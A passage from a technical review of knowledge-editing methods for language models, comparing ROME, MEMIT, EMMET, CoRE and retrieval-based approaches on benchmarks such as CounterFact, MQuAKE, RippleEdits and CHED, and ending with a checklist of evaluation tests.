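| RippleEdits | 1 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.543 |
| | 64 | 0.474 | 0.177 | 0.438 | 0.476 | |
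| | 2,048 | 0.461 | 0.018 | 0.390 | 0.453 | |

When the batch held only one example's facts, prompting did far better than MEMIT on MQuAKE and RippleEdits, the two datasets that test what follows from an edit. With 64 facts, most of that advantage was gone. MEMIT's scores hardly changed with batch size, partly because they were already poor on these two datasets with the smallest batch.

Putting every fact in the prompt stopped working between 64 and 512 facts, when the list no longer fitted in the models' context windows. Current models accept much longer prompts, so they would fit more facts before reaching this limit. Retrieval avoided the problem and ended slightly ahead of MEMIT on zsRE.

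Pohl and colleagues also ran the edited models on ordinary language tasks. Only two of these, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, separated the editors clearly. These are the results with 2,048 facts:

| GPT-J, 2,048 facts | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.3% | 4.10 | 49.5% |
| MEMIT | 66.8% | 4.40 | 48.9% |
| Retrieved facts in prompt | 66.0% | 4.67 | 49.1% |
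| All facts in prompt | 63.8% | 5.42 | 48.5% |
| LoRA | 47.4% | 93.1 | 42.0% |

MEMIT disturbed the model least on LAMBADA and was within a fraction of a point of retrieval on HellaSwag. LoRA did by far the most damage, reducing GPT-2 XL's LAMBADA accuracy to zero, but Pohl and colleagues had tuned it for batches of 16. The comparison is also a little unfair to prompting, because irrelevant facts distract the model only while they are in the prompt, whereas a weight edit affects every later use.

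The other tasks showed little, probably because GPT-J was already bad at them before editing. The unedited model scored 20.8% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 32% to 36% on the three parts of ANLI, which has three. These scores are close to chance, so damage from editing could hardly lower them. A test for damage therefore needs tasks on which the unedited model does well.

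### Letting the model finish its answer

Even greedy match usually relies on teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of a longer answer. Yang and colleagues tested single edits to Llama-3-8b on 3,000 questions from QAEdit, removing the usual shortcuts one by one. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the scoring | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
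| Usual scoring | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| Make the model continue from its own words | 0.851 | 0.786 |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Let the output run to its natural end | 0.556 | 0.529 |

The last change made the biggest difference, because many edited models gave the target answer and then kept generating text. One wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name repeatedly when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Another answered a question about India's upper house with the dataset's target answer, "Mary Kom", and then went on to write about her boxing career.

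The repetition would not affect a program that reads only the first line of the output, but a chatbot's users would see it. ROME scored higher, at 0.691, on the full set of 10,467 questions. That test may have ended answers at the first full stop or line break, which would cut off some of the extra text.

Scores for editing many facts are much worse under realistic conditions. When Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 QAEdit facts into Llama-3, MEMIT did best with all of them in a single update, but still scored below 30%. It got sharply worse as the batches got smaller. In the same model, its efficacy on a batch of 1,000 CounterFact facts, scored by comparing probabilities, was 97.7%. The datasets and settings also differ, so scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, but a near-perfect CounterFact score is a poor guide to the answers a user will get.

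### When other text comes first

Most tests put the edited question at the start of the prompt, but in a conversation something usually comes before it. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset, CHED, to test whether edits still hold when other text comes first. Before each CounterFact prompt, it adds a sentence containing the subject, the old answer, the new answer, or a word related to one of them. If the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, for example, the added sentence might be about FIBA, which governs international basketball.

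An edit passes only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one. The table gives the results after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its last column is the average score on five general tests of common sense, trivia, next-word prediction, academic knowledge and programming.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,000 edits | No text before | Sentence with the old answer | Sentence with a related word | Specificity | General tests |
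|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 34.7 | 47.1 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 34.8 | 47.6 |

Putting a related sentence before the question, such as one that mentions basketball before a question about Jordan, undid about half of MEMIT's edits. Random sentences did much less harm. The edit changes what the model retrieves at the subject's name, but later layers also use the earlier text, where a word like "basketball" or "FIBA" can still lead to the old answer. In a separate test with shorter outputs, MEMIT's success rate with related sentences was 73.9% when they were in the user's turn of a chat and 86.5% without the chat format.

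Park and colleagues' editor, CoRE, follows MEMIT, but when it searches for the new value it puts the subject, the old answer and the new answer in front of the prompt instead of MEMIT's random text. It also penalises differences between the hidden states that these openings produce. These changes helped most where MEMIT was weakest, with almost no loss of specificity or general ability.

EMMET had the best edit scores on Llama-3, but the last column shows that it wrecked the model. Accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 74.5% to 0.9%, far below guessing, so the model could no longer even answer in the expected form. The settings are the most likely cause, since EMMET makes stronger edits than MEMIT at the same $\lambda$, and Gupta and colleagues had found that the two methods did about equal damage to Llama-2-7B.

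### What follows from an edited fact

If a model learns that a company has a new chief executive, it should also change its answer to who the chief executive is married to. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests this with chains of two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model is then asked which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is based in.

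They edited the facts for one chain at a time and asked each question in three wordings, counting the chain as correct if the model answered any of the three wordings correctly.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chain answered directly | Chain answered step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original answers | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The model could state nearly all the new facts but rarely use them. It did better when it wrote out the intermediate steps, especially after ROME's edits, because it then wrote the name of the person or place it needed next, and that name triggered the edit.

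Larger batches made this worse, but most of the loss had already happened with a single chain. With step-by-step answers, MEMIT's score fell from 11.8 for one chain to 7.9 for 1,000 chains and 5.4 for 3,000.

A later experiment explains part of the failure. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit one of the two facts behind questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The first fact is that the tallest building is the Burj Khalifa, and the second is the country it is in. They had GPT-J answer without writing out intermediate steps.

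| Layer edited | Correct after editing the first fact | Correct after editing the second fact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The question doesn't name the Burj Khalifa, so the model has to work out the name internally. This usually happens after layer 5, too late for an edit stored at that layer under "Burj Khalifa" to have any effect. Editing a later layer helps, but edits there generalise less well to new wordings.

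He and colleagues therefore wrote the same fact into six layers. This raised the average over both kinds of question from 16.1% to 31.6%, with all of the gain coming from edits to the second fact. But on CounterFact, specificity fell from 76.3 to 17.0 and fluency from 621 to 290. The researchers computed each layer's edit as if it were the only one, so the combined edits were probably far too strong.

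### Other facts about the same subject

RippleEdits covers what CounterFact's specificity test leaves out, the other facts about the edited subject. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built it with six kinds of test. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for instance, these are some of the questions that follow:

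- **Logical consequences:** does the brother now have Prince as a sibling?
- **Two-step questions:** what is the profession of Prince's sibling, and who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records?
- **Other names:** who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson?
- **Other facts about the subject:** is Prince's mother still the same?

The remaining test checks whether the edited model still names Prince's existing sister. Cohen and colleagues made one edit at a time and kept only the edits that succeeded and the questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The unedited model would therefore score 100 on the question about Prince's mother.

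| GPT-2 XL, single edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Two-step, through the new answer | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Two-step, through the subject | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject | 37.6 | 39.1 |

A single edit erased more than 60% of the other facts about the subject, as one would expect since they share a key with the edited fact.

Other names worked much better, with a success rate of at least 86.8% in every setting. Yan and colleagues had found about 61% for ROME with rephrased names. The results may differ because Cohen and colleagues tested only names for which the model already knew the original fact.

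Among 200 of ROME's failures examined in each of three models, the model still gave its original answer in only 20% to 27%. In the rest, it avoided answering or wrote something wrong, so failed inferences often reflect new errors as well as old knowledge.

Newer tests have given similar results. Huang and colleagues used RippleEdits to count wanted and unwanted changes in GPT-J after edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET. The edits changed 58% to 60% of the related facts that should have changed, and about 66% of the facts that the model had known and should have kept.

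Batch size seems to make little difference here. When Huang and colleagues used MEMIT to write 839 requests into Llama-3 in batches of ten, the edited model scored 43.5 and 37.6 on the two preservation tests. When they wrote all the requests in one update, it scored about 41 and 35. In both runs they also wrote in the related facts, so making only the requested edits would probably give worse results on tests of the edits' consequences.

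### General abilities

Collapse after a long series of edits is easy to notice, but a partial loss of reasoning ability is harder to spot because the model still writes fluent text. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* tracked performance on general tasks as the number of edits and, separately, the batch size increased in GPT-2 XL and the first two generations of Llama.

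*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* extends such tests to a model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Ten sequential edits with ROME lowered average accuracy on the reasoning tests by only 2.7 points, but after 100 edits it was close to zero. With AlphaEdit, accuracy was almost unchanged after 100 edits.

Edits also failed in a new way when the model reasoned through a problem. The edited model sometimes started with the new fact and then reverted to the old one, or produced a made-up explanation to reconcile the two. Even with single edits, ROME succeeded on only 36% of zsRE questions and AlphaEdit on 43%.

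The paper's explanation starts from the model's hidden states. Across $n$ inputs, these vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction $k$, the typical size of the signal in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. An edit that moves the state by $c_k$ in that direction causes a relative change of

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

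In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 300 and the smallest is below 0.00001. Even a tiny movement in the weakest direction is therefore far larger than is normal for that direction.

But a large relative change may be harmless. The model may not use its weakest directions, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding noise to the weakest directions of Llama-3's weight matrices hardly affected performance. They tested directions of weights, not hidden states, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The new paper does report a correlation of −0.96 between the typical relative change and MEMIT's efficacy over a series of edits. However, as edits accumulate, the change grows and efficacy falls, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was weak.

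The same paper defines locality as the share of unrelated answers that stay the same after editing, so an unedited model should score 100. Its table gives the unedited DeepSeek model 15.5, presumably because the researchers compared the answers with the dataset's rather than the model's original ones. AlphaEdit's score of 8.0 after sequential edits is therefore a drop of about half from 15.5, which is serious but not a near-total loss.

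### Leaving the weights alone

The strongest competitor in that study was SCR, which looks up relevant facts in a text store and adds them to the prompt. On the DeepSeek model, after the full series of updates, SCR answered 90% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit. On questions that required using the new fact, SCR scored 45.3 and AlphaEdit scored 7.6. SCR's locality score was 15.5, the same as before editing.

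Retrieval slows each answer, because the system has to search the store and the model has to read a longer prompt. A weight edit takes longer to make but doesn't slow later answers. This difference could still matter for a handful of facts that a model will use millions of times.

Retrieval can also fail as the store grows. Zhong and colleagues built a system called MeLLo that splits a question into smaller ones, answers each from the model's own knowledge, and checks the answer against the closest fact in the store. On their invented facts it beat MEMIT at every size, but it also lost accuracy:

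| MQuAKE, invented facts | 1 chain | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with MEMIT | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J with MeLLo | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with MeLLo | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

On questions about real changes from Wikidata, each involving only one new fact, GPT-3.5's score with MeLLo fell only from 91.1 to 85.5 as the store grew from 1 to 1,868 facts, while GPT-J's fell from 85.9 to 30.7. A model that follows instructions well therefore uses a large store much more effectively.

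Some methods keep the new facts in a separate module instead of in text. SERAC, an early example, had worked with up to 75 edits by the time Meng and colleagues introduced MEMIT. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) trains a small network that replaces the model's internal representation of a subject as the model runs. For Llama-2-7B, this network takes up 64 MB however many edits it holds. That is exactly the size of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 32-bit numbers, so its capacity is presumably limited too.

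Storing edits separately doesn't guarantee good answers either. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, an external memory called GRACE had perfect specificity, leaving every unrelated answer in Llama-3 intact after 1,000 edits, but the model gave the new answer only 2.2% of the time.

For larger comparisons, *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, the dataset used in StableEdit's test with 500,000 facts. Thede and colleagues use it to compare weight editing with retrieval and continued fine-tuning, the comparison someone with a large, growing list of facts needs.

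### A list of tests

Each test below needs a run on the unedited model first, since a low score means little without knowing where the model started.

| Test | How to run it | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Output match | Ask the edited question, let the model finish, and have a person or a second model judge the whole answer | The new answer beats the old one in probability, but the model outputs neither or adds false text |
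| Paraphrases | Reword the question, then repeat it after a sentence that mentions the old answer | The edit depends on one wording, or the old answer returns in conversation |
| Nearby facts | Ask about similar subjects and about other facts concerning the edited subject | The edit spreads through similar or shared keys |
| Earlier edits | After every update, ask again about a sample from each earlier batch | New edits overwrite old ones |
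| Inferences | Ask reverse and two-step questions, with and without written reasoning | The model can repeat the fact but can't use it |
| General tasks | Use next-word prediction, reasoning and any task that matters to the user, provided the unedited model does well on it | The edits succeed but the model loses other abilities |
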